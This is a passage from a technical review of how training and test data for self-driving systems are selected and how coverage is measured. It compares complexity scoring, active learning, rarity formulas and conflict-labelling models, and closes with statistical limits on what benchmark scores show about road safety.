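The product runs over the classes, and n_c is the number of objects of class c in the frame. A frame with 12 vehicles and nothing else scores 13/12, or 1.1. A frame with eight vehicles, three pedestrians and a cyclist also has 12 objects but scores (9 × 4 × 2)/12 = 6. Without the cyclist it would score 3.3.

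The program multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and takes the clips with the highest totals, skipping any that overlap. Detection and forecasting have separate weights, which the team tuned by experiment but did not publish. So far the method resembles Argoverse 2's interestingness score.

Ranking alone could fill the set with similar busy junctions. A second step therefore finds how far each remaining clip is from the most similar clip already chosen, and adds the clip with the largest distance. Suppose every clip had only two scores, crowdedness and path curvature, and the set already contained clip A (9, 2) and clip B (8, 6).

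| Candidate | Scores | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to the nearer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another busy junction | (8, 3) | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Quiet straight road | (2, 1) | 7.1 | 7.8 | 7.1 |
| Winding road, some traffic | (5, 9) | 8.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The program adds the quiet road first, although it is the least complex of the three, and then the winding road. This step can therefore bring back some of the ordinary driving that the ranking left out.

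The real method also uses each clip's location and compares clips frame by frame, so one unusual moment is enough to make a clip distant from the others. A detection error could have the same effect, for example if the software wrongly reported 40 pedestrians in a single frame.

For the active-learning sets, the team trained a forecasting model on 250 random clips and ran it on the rest. The model outputs a spread of likely positions for each road user. The team measured the model's uncertainty by adding up the entropy of these spreads, then took the clips with the highest totals. Active learning normally repeats this cycle, but the team did it only once because retraining and rescoring so many clips took too much computation. The selection also had no step to add variety, so this baseline is a fairly weak version of active learning.

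### More bicycles, better averages

These results are from a randomly chosen test set. The detection score is mean average precision (higher is better). Forecasting error is the distance between predicted and actual positions over five seconds, averaged over models and classes (lower is better).

| Training clips chosen by | Detection, 1,000 clips | Detection, 3,000 clips | Forecasting error, 1,000 clips | Forecasting error, 3,000 clips |
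|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.543 | 0.594 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Active learning | 0.532 | 0.587 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Complexity scores | 0.575 | 0.624 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Choosing clips by complexity score worked best in every column. For forecasting, 1,000 clips chosen this way were better than 3,000 random ones. The 3,000 random clips were better for detection, so a team that can label cheaply might do as well there by labelling more random clips.

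Choosing clips by score instead of at random improved bicycle detection most, from 0.202 to 0.277 averaged over the five models trained on 1,000 clips. Pedestrian detection rose from 0.671 to 0.702, and vehicle detection fell from 0.756 to 0.745. Bicycles therefore account for about four fifths of the net gain. This fits the class-diversity formula, and the clips chosen by score contained many more bicycles. A much simpler rule that selected clips only for bicycles might have achieved much of the same gain, but the team did not test one.

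### The "hard" test set

The team also made a second test set, called "hard", by applying its own complexity method to the test recordings. A training set chosen by the same method is likely to resemble the hard test set, so the random test set gives a fairer comparison of the methods.

Detection scores on the hard set were no lower than on the random one. With 1,000 training clips, they were 0.545 for random sampling, 0.545 for active learning and 0.588 for selection by complexity score. Clips that the team scored as more complex were therefore not necessarily harder for a detector. The hard set probably contained more bicycles, which may have raised its detection scores. Average precision tends to rise when a class is more common in the test set, because correct detections then outnumber false alarms by more.

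The published forecasting errors rose on the hard set, to 0.95 for random sampling, 0.79 for active learning and 0.74 for the scores. But much of this rise comes from three figures that can't be right. For bicycles on the random test set, one model, ESP, has an average error of 0.40 over all its guesses but an error of 1.01 for its best guess, which can't be worse than the average. ESP's results for the other two training sets have the same problem. Without ESP's average bicycle errors, the overall error on the hard set is higher than on the random test set for random sampling (0.91 against 0.87), lower for active learning (0.77 against 0.79) and the same for the scores (0.72). The ranking of the three methods doesn't change.

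With 3,000 training clips, the figures are consistent, and the overall error is almost the same on both test sets. But on the hard set, the average error was 29% higher for vehicles and 17% lower for bicycles.

### Clips chosen by one model and used by another

The model that chose the active-learning clips had the same backbone, or main network, as ILVM, one of the three forecasting models. These are the forecasting errors on the random test set after training on 3,000 clips:

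| Model | Random sampling | Active learning | Complexity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILVM | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| MultiPath | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| ESP | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Active learning reduced ILVM's error by 12%, MultiPath's by 10% and ESP's by 2%, and it matched selection by complexity score only for ILVM. ILVM was also the only model that detected vehicles better after active learning than after random sampling. A model is uncertain about situations that it handles badly, and a model with a different design may have other weaknesses. But the evidence is limited, because with 1,000 clips ESP gained more from active learning than ILVM did.

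Research on language models had raised the same concern. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018) trained a network to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Its accuracy was 86.7% with random training sentences, 87.6% with sentences it had selected itself and 85.8% with sentences selected by a different type of network. The effect varied by task. For recognising names in text, data selected by another model still gave better results than random data. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) found that data selected by one transformer language model generally transfers well to another.

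Benchmark makers have good reason to be cautious about active learning, because datasets often outlive the algorithms of their time, as *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) points out. Active learning would also make a test set unfair, because clips chosen for confusing one detector would put that detector at a disadvantage and make a rival with different weaknesses look better than it is.

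### Later comparisons with planners

In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues compared methods of selecting data to train a planner. They started with a small random training set and added ten-second clips from either the unfiltered recordings behind NAVSIM or NAVSIM's filtered training set. They scored the planner out of 100, using an extended version of NAVSIM's score.

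| Clips added by | 4,000 unfiltered clips | 1,600 filtered clips |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| Uncertainty | 73.5 | 87.8 |
| Random sampling | 80.4 | 88.6 |
| Diversity | 83.6 | 89.3 |
| MOSAIC | 84.3 | 90.2 |

The diversity method selects clips to cover as much variety as possible, like the second step of Sadat and colleagues' method, but it measures the distance between clips with a neural network's features instead of handwritten scores. MOSAIC, the team's own method, first groups the clips, in this case by city. It uses short training runs to estimate how much each city's clips improve the planner, then repeatedly takes clips from the city with the largest expected gain. It took clips from Boston and Singapore first, then increasingly from Pittsburgh, and began to use Las Vegas only after about 2,500 clips. Because MOSAIC relies on the planner's results, the clips it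 selects may suit that planner better than they suit other planners.

Selecting clips by uncertainty did worse than random sampling, as it had for detection at Uber. Adding 4,000 clips chosen this way improved the planner by only 1.5 points. The method doesn't check for variety, so it may have chosen many similar clips.

In both experiments, the test scenes had passed NAVSIM's filter, which removes easy driving. A random sample of unfiltered clips contains a lot of easy driving, so it matches the test scenes poorly. This mismatch probably explains part of the advantage of careful selection. When the training clips were filtered too, MOSAIC's lead over random sampling shrank from 3.9 points to 1.6.

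In *Are All Data Necessary?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found that variety helped when they removed training data from nuPlan. They divided the space around the car into a grid, counted how often the recorded paths passed through each cell, and kept the samples that spread the counts most evenly. This mainly removed samples of the car standing still or driving straight. With 40% of the data removed, the planner scored 84.5, compared with 84.2 for the full set and 78.0 when the same share was removed at random. The exact gap between the method and random removal is uncertain, because removing 30% at random gave a lower score (74.7) than removing 40%.

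Active learning has done better when a detector chooses data for itself over several rounds. In *Streamlining the Development of Active Learning Methods in Real-World Object Detection*, Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that choosing images by entropy beat random sampling by up to 7 points on KITTI and BDD100K, and that giving extra weight to rare classes added another 1 to 1.5 points. In *HeAL3D*, Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp (2025) used 24% of KITTI's samples to match the accuracy of training on all of them. Neither result shows whether the chosen data would help a different model as much, so both are consistent with the results from Uber.

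### Near-duplicate video frames

Neighbouring video frames look almost identical, but most driving datasets can't be used to measure how much this repetition matters, because they have labels for only a few frames per second or, in BDD100K, one frame per video. Avena, Sobrinho and colleagues introduced AVADiP-DFS in *Which Frames Matter?* (2026) to measure it. The benchmark has 160 ten-second dashcam clips, with all 48,000 frames labelled. Selection methods pick training frames from 110 of the clips, and the test uses every frame of 35 others. Every training run has the same number of updates, so a detector trained on fewer frames sees each one more often.

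The team's own method, SHIFT, adds up the visual change from frame to frame and picks a candidate each time the total grows by a fixed amount, so it picks few while the car waits at a red light. It then builds the set by repeatedly adding the candidate that increases the set's variety the most. It needs no labels. The table gives mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training frames per clip | Random | Evenly spaced | SHIFT |
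|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 28.9 |
| 30 | 24.4 | 24.9 | 31.6 |
| 100 | 25.4 | 26.3 | 31.9 |
| All 300 | 25.3 | 25.3 | 25.3 |

Labelling all 300 frames was no better than labelling 100 at random. Yoon and Choi (2023), in *Exploring Video Frame Redundancies for Efficient Data Sampling and Annotation*, had found something similar in BDD100K clips labelled at five frames a second. Training on every second or third labelled frame worked better than training on all of them, and evenly spaced frames worked better than random ones at every sample size.

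SHIFT's large lead needs confirmation. With ten frames per clip and no variety step, it still scored 29.3, while evenly spaced frames scored 21.7. SHIFT spaces frames by equal amounts of visual change instead of time, which seems too small a difference to add almost eight points, especially since another method that favours visual change scored 19.1. That other method's score also fell from 27.1 to 22.6 when it was given more frames, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

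### Data for training and data for testing

Avena and colleagues selected only training frames and left the test set whole. A training set can overrepresent bicycles tenfold as long as it produces a better model, which researchers can check on separate test data. They have no equally simple check for a test set. If a selection method lowers the scores, it may have found important failures or blurred images and wrong labels.

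An experiment at NVIDIA shows how much the choice of test data can matter. In *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2020), Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues compared two ways of choosing images from night recordings to improve the detection of people and bicycles. Human experts chose about 19,000 images, and an active-learning system chose about as many after searching two million. The team kept a tenth of each selection for testing. The table shows the gains, in points of average precision, over a detector trained without the new images.

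| Test images | Class | Trained on experts' images | Trained on active-learning images |
|---|---|---|---|
| From both selections | Bicycles | +1.36 | +5.94 |
| From both selections | People | +0.74 | +3.28 |
| Experts' images only | Bicycles | +2.28 | +3.18 |
| Experts' images only | People | +1.28 | +1.35 |

The images chosen by active learning were at least as useful as those the experts chose, even on the experts' own test. But the fourfold advantage the paper emphasises appears only when about half of the test images also come from active learning. On the company's older general test set, the new detectors performed about the same as the original one, so that test could not show the improvement at night.

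The test data can also change which selection method looks best. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues ranked five active-learning methods on BDD100K's validation images and again on CODA, another set of driving images. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.6, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. Some of the methods differed by less than 0.2 points, so small changes in their scores could have reordered them.

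Near-duplicate frames mostly waste labels in a training set, but in a test set they make the result look more certain than it is. The 10,500 test frames in AVADiP-DFS, for example, come from only 35 short clips. Glazner, Tsfaty and colleagues (2025) group similar frames before splitting the dataset, to keep copies of training scenes out of the test set.

A test set can include more than the usual share of rare cases and still describe ordinary driving if its makers sample at random and record the rate for each kind of clip. If they take one in ten clips with a cyclist and one in a hundred of the others, they can restore the original mix by giving each of the other clips ten times the weight of a cyclist clip. A test set made only of the highest-scoring clips can't be corrected this way, because clips below the cut-off had no chance of being included.

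## How coverage is measured

Calculating coverage requires first stating what a dataset is supposed to cover. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes coverage of the operational design domain from coverage of the driving a company has recorded. If the domain includes snow but the company's cars never drove in it, the dataset could do well on the second measure and badly on the first.

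Researchers have defined the full range of situations against which coverage is measured in four main ways: as a list of conditions, as a taxonomy of unusual cases, through the words in scene descriptions, and as a set of events that a trained model recognises.

### Crossing lists of conditions

BDD100K's tags can be used to measure coverage. They describe six kinds of weather (clear, partly cloudy, overcast, rainy, snowy and foggy), six types of scene (city street, residential street, highway, car park, petrol station and tunnel) and three times of day (day, night, and dawn or dusk), which gives 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 combinations. Coverage is the share of these combinations that appear in at least one frame, or in a chosen minimum number of frames.

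If the 100,000 labelled frames were spread evenly, each cell would hold about 926. Only 181 frames show fog and 40 show petrol stations. If fog is as common at petrol stations as elsewhere, the expected number of frames showing both is 181 × 40 / 100,000, or about 0.07, so that combination is probably missing at every time of day. Other cells hardly make sense, such as snow in a tunnel, and deleting them from the list raises the coverage without adding any frames.

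The 108 cells also don't describe what anyone is doing. Suppose the list also had eight kinds of road user and ten manoeuvres, such as turning left or cutting in. Heidecker, Susetzky and colleagues (2023) labelled further conditions for BDD100K in *Context Information for Corner Case Detection in Highly Automated Driving*, including whether the road is wet and whether the windscreen is dirty. The table shows how the number of cells grows if each of these two conditions has two values. Its last column gives the number of pairs of values, which are much easier to cover.

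| Conditions | Cells | Test frames per cell, if even | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, scene, time of day | 108 | 185 | 72 |
| Plus 8 kinds of road user | 864 | 23 | 192 |
| Plus 10 manoeuvres | 8,640 | 2.3 | 422 |
| Plus wet road, dirty windscreen | 34,560 | 0.6 | 558 |

### Pairwise coverage

Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values from different attributes appear together in at least one frame. BDD100K's tags form 72 such pairs: 36 of weather and scene, 18 of weather and time, and 18 of scene and time. Each frame supplies one pair of each kind, so 36 well-chosen frames could cover all 72. Two thirds of the 108 possible combinations of weather, scene and time would still be missing.

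The idea comes from software testing, and *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) applied it to driving data. With n conditions of at most m values each, there are at most

n(n − 1)/2 × m²

pairs, compared with up to mⁿ full combinations. For ten conditions with five values each, that is 1,125 pairs against almost 9.8 million combinations. The calculation works only if every frame has a label for every condition.

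A dataset can cover every pair of conditions and still lack a combination of three. Suppose it contains rain at night on an empty road, a pedestrian on a dry night, and a pedestrian in daytime rain. It covers all three pairs of rain, night and pedestrian, but it can't be used to test whether software detects a pedestrian on a rainy night. A pair also counts as covered whether it appears in one frame or a thousand, so full pairwise coverage doesn't mean that there are enough examples to measure a success rate.

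*WM-Cov* (2026) combines pairs with single values in a score for simulated test drives:

coverage = α × Σ w_d × Cov_d + (1 − α) × Cov_pair

Cov_d is the share of values in list d that occur at least once, w_d is the weight of that list, and Cov_pair is the share of selected pairs that occur at least once. Six BDD100K frames that together show every weather, scene type and time of day cover 100% of the single values but only 18 of the 72 pairs, or 25%. Their score is 62.5% with α = 0.5 and 92.5% with α = 0.9. Readers therefore need the lists and weights to interpret a coverage percentage.

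### Taxonomies of corner cases

Crossed tags mostly describe ordinary driving. Researchers have written taxonomies for unusual situations, or corner cases. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) gives examples for a set of levels taken from a 2020 paper. The levels are ordered from easiest to hardest to detect, at least in theory. For each kind of case, the last column adds a dataset that contains such cases.

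| Level | What is unusual | Examples | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Some or all of the pixels | Dead pixels, a leaf on the windscreen, low sun | WildDash |
| Domain | The general surroundings | Heavy snow, traffic driving on the left | ACDC |
| Object | The kind of object | A bear, a person with a walking frame | Lost and Found |
| Scene | The place or number of known objects | A fallen tree, a demonstration | KITScenes LongTail |
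| Scenario | What happens over time | A person stepping out from behind a trailer | WOD-E2E |

The scenario level includes dangerous situations that the software has encountered before, such as overtaking a cyclist, and harmless ones that are new to it, such as joining a motorway.

*An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (2021) extended the levels to lidar and radar. In *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022) reproduce its examples, including a broken lidar mirror and black cars that disappear from the point cloud. The extended version groups the levels into sensor, content and temporal layers. It also has a method layer for cases that a particular model fails on because its training data were incomplete.

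A taxonomy can show that a dataset has no cases of some kind, but it doesn't show what percentage of possible cases the dataset covers. Nobody can list every object that might lie on a road, so there is no total to divide by.

Sensor faults are probably the largest gap in public data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reports that datasets for adverse conditions mostly cover weather and contain few hardware, calibration or software faults. Dataset makers often remove such data, as the nuScenes team did when it discarded clips with poorly aligned sensors. Possenti and colleagues have released 94 routines that add artificial faults to camera, lidar and radar recordings at four levels of severity. Researchers can use them to supply the missing faults without damaging a sensor, though an artificial fault may not look exactly like a real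 one.

Taxonomies also depend on what their authors consider normal. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as a corner case at the scene level. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object to treating jams as anomalies, because BMW and Daimler had automated driving systems that worked only in jams. They define a corner case by the training data instead:

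P(x, y) ≈ 0

Here x is what the sensor records, y is its label, and P is their probability under the training data. So fog is a corner case for a model trained on Cityscapes but not for one trained on ACDC.

This definition is useful for finding gaps in a training set but less useful for comparing test sets, because the set of corner cases changes with every model. It also excludes dangers already familiar to the model, such as a child running out from behind a parked car. Schmidt and colleagues accept that such cases require knowledge beyond a single image.

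### CODA: objects outside the class lists

Object-level corner cases are concrete enough to search for. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) built *CODA* by searching KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, a collection of a million scenes from Chinese cities. An object qualified if it blocked the car's path or was about to, and if it was either outside six common classes or an unusual example of one of them.

A program first narrowed down ONCE, using only camera images and lidar points:

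- It removed the ground from the point cloud and grouped the remaining points into objects.
- It drew a box around each object in the camera image.
- It discarded boxes that mostly covered background, such as buildings and trees, according to a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes.
- It discarded boxes around objects that an ordinary detector had recognised.

This left about 10% of the million scenes, and people picked 1,057 of them, or 0.1% of the total. The team also looked through uncommon objects that annotators had already boxed in KITTI and nuScenes, and kept 309 scenes from KITTI and 134 from nuScenes.

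The 0.1% figure is probably an underestimate. When the team tested the program on the unusual objects in KITTI, it found 45% of the large ones and 24% of the medium-sized ones. As in Waymo's search for rare cases, reviewers couldn't recover what the program had missed.

Most of CODA's 5,937 objects, which span 34 classes, are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment. They count as corner cases because they fall outside six common classes taken from another dataset, SODA10M. But cones and barriers are both scored classes in the nuScenes benchmark, so the number of corner cases in a dataset can depend on which list of common classes is used.

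Li and colleagues measured average recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, averaged over stricter and looser requirements for the boxes to overlap. These are some of the better results from 2022:

| Detector | Trained on | Recall on that dataset | Recall on CODA | Common classes in CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6% | 8.3% | 27.2% |
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% |
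| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8% | 10.1% | 29.5% |

The best score of any detector on all of CODA was 12.8%. Much of the drop occurred because detectors are trained to ignore anything outside their class lists. Recall also fell for cars, pedestrians and other common classes. This was partly a result of how CODA was built, since the search kept common objects that a detector had missed.

The detectors in the table have fixed class lists. Newer models trained on images and text from the web can recognise many more kinds of object, but they can lose some of that ability when developers adapt them to driving. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the driving model RecogDrive misses kerbs and rocks that the general model it was built on recognised.

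### Scenario coverage in safety standards

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization deal with driving scenarios. In ISO 21448, ISO (2022) covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, for example because a detector doesn't recognise an overturned lorry. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

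| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers have to judge whether the remaining risk from known hazardous scenarios is acceptable and evaluate the unknown hazardous scenarios in Area 3. A grid of conditions helps with the known scenarios. To discover unknown ones, developers need driving data chosen without that grid, which is another use for a random sample.

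According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the standard's 2019 predecessor suggested combinatorial testing, of which pairwise coverage is a simple form. The review also cautions that neural networks are brittle, so passing one test in a cell is weak evidence that they would pass a slightly different one.

ISO 34502, also from 2022, sets out a scenario-based safety evaluation for automated driving, but only on motorways and similar roads with restricted access. Japan proposed the standard, and its economy ministry, METI, describes steps that include setting a safety target, such as doing better than a competent driver; choosing ranges for quantities such as other vehicles' speeds; and finding the critical scenarios within those ranges. A developer might test a cut-in at ten gaps and nine relative speeds, which makes 90 tests of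 one event, and recordings are unlikely to supply them all.

### Rarity from the words in a description

Two datasets from 2026 calculate how rare a scene is from a written description of it. They use inverse document frequency, a formula from text search that gives a high score to words found in few documents:

r(e) = log((N + c) / (n_e + c))

N is the number of images, n_e is the number whose descriptions mention element e, and c is a constant that keeps the rarest words from dominating.

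Mao and colleagues used it to build Fidelity Driving Bench from about 200,000 scenes in 15 datasets. A language model extracted the objects and road features from each description. An image's score is the sum of r(e) over its elements, multiplied by

(k + 1) / (k × (1 − b + b × n/n_avg) + 1)

where n is the number of objects in the image, n_avg is the average for the dataset, and k and b set the strength of the correction. The factor is 1 for an image with an average number of objects and smaller for a crowded one, so a long list of common objects doesn't add up to a high score.

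For *TaCarla*, Gorgülü, Dağ and colleagues (2026) average over the words of a description instead of summing. They then rescale the results so that the most common description scores 0 and the rarest scores 1.

Suppose that, out of 200,000 images, 180,000 show cars, 100,000 show pedestrians, 80,000 show traffic lights and five show a ship. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the rarities are 0.11 for cars, 0.69 for pedestrians, 0.92 for traffic lights and 10.41 for ships. All three images in the table have an average number of objects.

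| Image | Elements | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waiting at the kerb | Car, traffic light, pedestrian | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| Pedestrian stepping in front of the car | Car, traffic light, pedestrian | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| Ship moored beside the road | Car, traffic light, ship | 11.44 | 3.81 |

The ship gets by far the highest score although it endangers no one, and the two pedestrians score the same. "Ship" really is among the rare terms in Fidelity Driving Bench, along with "geese" and "police officer". Describing actions as well as objects would help, but "steps" and "waits" are both common words.

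Mao and colleagues reduced this problem by having people check the roughly 2,500 highest-scoring images and keep the 1,000 most challenging and uncommon. The reviewers could remove a harmless ship, but they never saw dangerous scenes that had ordinary descriptions. The formula is better suited to the benchmark's purpose. The benchmark tests how much general knowledge a model loses when developers train it on driving data, and recognising a ship is a fair test of that.

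Anyone with the descriptions can repeat the calculation, which is an advantage over Gemini's rarity ratings for WOD-E2E. But the scores measure how rare something is in the collection, not on the road. Fidelity Driving Bench includes WOD-E2E and other sets of unusual scenes, so whatever the makers of those sets searched for will seem more common than it is.

TaCarla's 2.85 million frames come from the CARLA driving simulator, and a program writes their descriptions from the simulator's labels. Its rarity scores separate ordinary driving from manoeuvres fairly well, with route-following at about 0 and overtaking cyclists higher. Gorgülü and colleagues trained one planner on all the data and again on only the frames with a rarity score above 0. The planner's closed-loop driving score was 53.0 out of 100 with all the data and 59.3 with the filtered data. By the rarity formula, only the most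 common description scores exactly 0, so the filter probably removed little except ordinary route-following, much as NAVSIM's filter does. The test had only 36 scenarios, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

### SCOUT: a model that labels conflicts

Reading or describing every clip is slow, so Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, built *SCOUT* to label them faster. Their list of events comes from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving that classified conflicts between road users, such as a car turning across another's path.

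SCOUT takes the numerical features that a car's perception software has already computed from its sensor data. For each scene of 5 to 15 seconds, it outputs a yes or no for each of 68 kinds of conflict. Counting the yeses across a fleet's recordings shows which kinds are scarce.

Yildiz and colleagues had 90,000 scenes, 10,000 of them with reference labels. They trained Google's image-and-text model Gemma 3 on 8,000 of the labeled scenes and had it label the 80,000 unlabeled ones. They then trained SCOUT on Gemma's labels and tested both models on the remaining 2,000 reference scenes. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of reported conflicts that are real.

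| Model | F1 | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 0.84 | 69 s |
| SCOUT | 0.80 | 7 s |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 0.58 | 2 s |

SCOUT is around 100 times as fast as a person, who takes 10 to 15 minutes per scene. How well it agrees with people is less clear, because the paper calls the reference labels human in some places but attributes them to a mostly automated tool designed by experts when it describes the data. SCOUT may therefore have learned to imitate another program.

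Two of the agreement figures for Gemma are also hard to reconcile. All 68 answers matched the reference in 76.2% of scenes, but only 84.5% of individual answers matched. If both figures are right, Gemma got an average of about 44 of the 68 answers wrong in the other scenes. The 84.5% figure probably leaves out some of the correct "no" answers.

False alarms and missed conflicts can cancel out in a coverage count. With SCOUT's average precision of 0.82 and recall of 0.79, a fleet with 1,000 real conflicts would get a count of about 963, which is close to the true total even though 173 of those counted are false and 210 real ones are missing. Rare conflicts are more of a problem. If a conflict occurs in one scene in 10,000, the 90,000 scenes contain nine. A false alarm in one scene in 1,000 would add 90 more, making a dangerous gap in the data look well covered. The published scores are averages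 over groups of conflicts, so they don't show how often false alarms hide such gaps.

### Situations missing from every list

A coverage grid can show a gap only in a category that someone has defined. Similarly, the rarity formula can't score a word that appears in none of the descriptions, and SCOUT has no output for a conflict outside its 68 types. A taxonomy has a category for unknown objects, but that category doesn't show which objects are missing or how many there are.

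*Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) also argues that many corner cases are by definition missing from the description of an operational design domain, because the people who wrote the description didn't expect them. Combining the listed conditions can produce some unusual cases, but not events that depend on the order in which things happen.

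Uřičář and colleagues warn that when a project fixes its list of requirements at the start, the list tends to determine which scenarios its drivers look for. The resulting recordings are therefore poor evidence that the list is complete.

Roads also change, so even a good list goes out of date. A list of road users from 2015 would probably not have included rental e-scooters, so a dataset with no e-scooters could still have covered 100% of that list after they appeared on the streets.

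## What a benchmark score says about safety

Even if a dataset covered every situation on a good list, its score would not show how often a car using the same software would fail on the road. That also depends on how common each situation is:

overall failure rate = Σ w_s × f_s

Here w_s is the share of driving that consists of situation s, and f_s is how often the system fails in it. The failure rate on a random sample estimates the whole sum, but the sample has too few examples of each rare situation to measure its f_s. A curated set can measure f_s for rare situations but gives no information about w_s.

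### How much the rare cases contribute

Suppose rare situations make up 0.03% of driving, roughly Waymo's estimate for its long-tail search. Suppose also that a system fails in 20% of those situations and in 0.01% of the rest of driving.

| Driving | Share | Failure rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.03% | 20% | 0.006% |
| Ordinary | 99.97% | 0.01% | 0.010% |
| All | 100% | 0.016% | 0.016% |

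The rare situations cause about 37% of all failures. A random test of 20,000 clips would contain about six rare clips and produce 3.2 failures on average, 1.2 in the rare clips and two in the ordinary ones. If developers halved the failure rate in rare situations, the average would fall only to 2.6, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. On 1,505 rare clips, the size of the WOD-E2E test set, the same improvement would cut failures from about 301 to 151.

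The curated set can also rank systems in the wrong order. Suppose a second system fails in 10% of rare situations and 0.02% of ordinary ones. It would score much better than the first system on the rare clips, but its overall failure rate would be higher, at 0.023% compared with 0.016%.

Multiplying a curated set's failure rate by the share of driving that involves such rare situations estimates how much they add to the overall failure rate, but only if the share is accurate. Waymo has published two figures for it, 0.03% and 0.003%. With the lower figure, rare situations would cause about 6% of the failures in the first example. The units must also match, but Waymo's share is measured in miles, while its benchmark counts clips.

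### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

Under the rule of three, n tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

If a system passed all 1,505 of WOD-E2E's test clips, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.2%, or one failure in 500. At the earlier estimate of one such event per driver every three weeks, 1,000 cars could still have about 35 failures a year. The bound applies only to situations like those Waymo selected, and a perfect result in a category with 100 clips would give a bound of 3%. Clips from the same street or drive are not fully independent, which weakens the result further.

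### The miles needed to bound a death rate

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, found that autonomous cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. The rule of three explains the lower figure. The table uses the report's human rates, as reproduced in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

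| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

This test is hard to pass, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers would take far more driving. By a simple approximation, a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have to drive about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths, to show with 95% confidence that it is safer.

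Kalra (2016) calculated in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover the 275 million miles, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Paddock said in a RAND statement that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety. That is right for deaths but too pessimistic for crashes, since human drivers would have about 19 reported crashes in that distance.

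### The curse of rarity

Rare events also make training inefficient. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, describe a network that learns by averaging over many samples to work out how to adjust itself. They assume that ordinary driving adds only noise to this average, while all the useful information comes from critical events, which make up a share ρ of the samples. They then compare two estimates of the adjustment, one using every sample and one that sets the ordinary samples' contributions to zero:

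variance with all samples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance with critical samples only

If ρ is 0.03%, including the ordinary samples makes the variance at least 3,333 times as large, so a developer would need that many times as much driving to get an equally precise estimate.

The factor depends on ordinary samples being as noisy as critical ones, which Liu and Feng consider realistic early in training. Their other assumption, that ordinary driving contributes nothing on average, is harder to accept for a whole driving system. In the example above, ordinary driving causes over 60% of the failures, and a developer who discarded the data from it would miss them.

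Liu and Feng also warn against collecting only crashes. A system needs examples of near misses to learn what prevented a crash. These moments are hard to find because much of a drive that ends in a crash may be ordinary.

### What happens after the system decides

A recording can't show the consequences of a decision that the recorded driver didn't make. Suppose a planner steers slightly too far left and ends up 30 cm from the human driver's path after three seconds. An open-loop test puts the car back on the recorded path for the next scene, so the error is 30 cm every time. On the road, the car would be 1.5 m off after 15 seconds unless the planner corrected itself, and the planner might never have trained on views from that position.

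*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this as one of four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Open-loop tests also penalise reasonable alternatives to the recorded path, and usually lack reactions from other road users. Closed-loop results depend on chance and on details of the simulator and the software that turns a path into steering and braking.

Simulators differ in how they move the other road users. *DriveE2E* compares three kinds of test:

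| Test | What the planner sees | Other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | The recording | Follow their recorded paths |
| *DriveE2E* | Simulated views from the car's new position | Follow their recorded paths |
| Typical closed-loop | Simulated views | A program controls them, so they can react |

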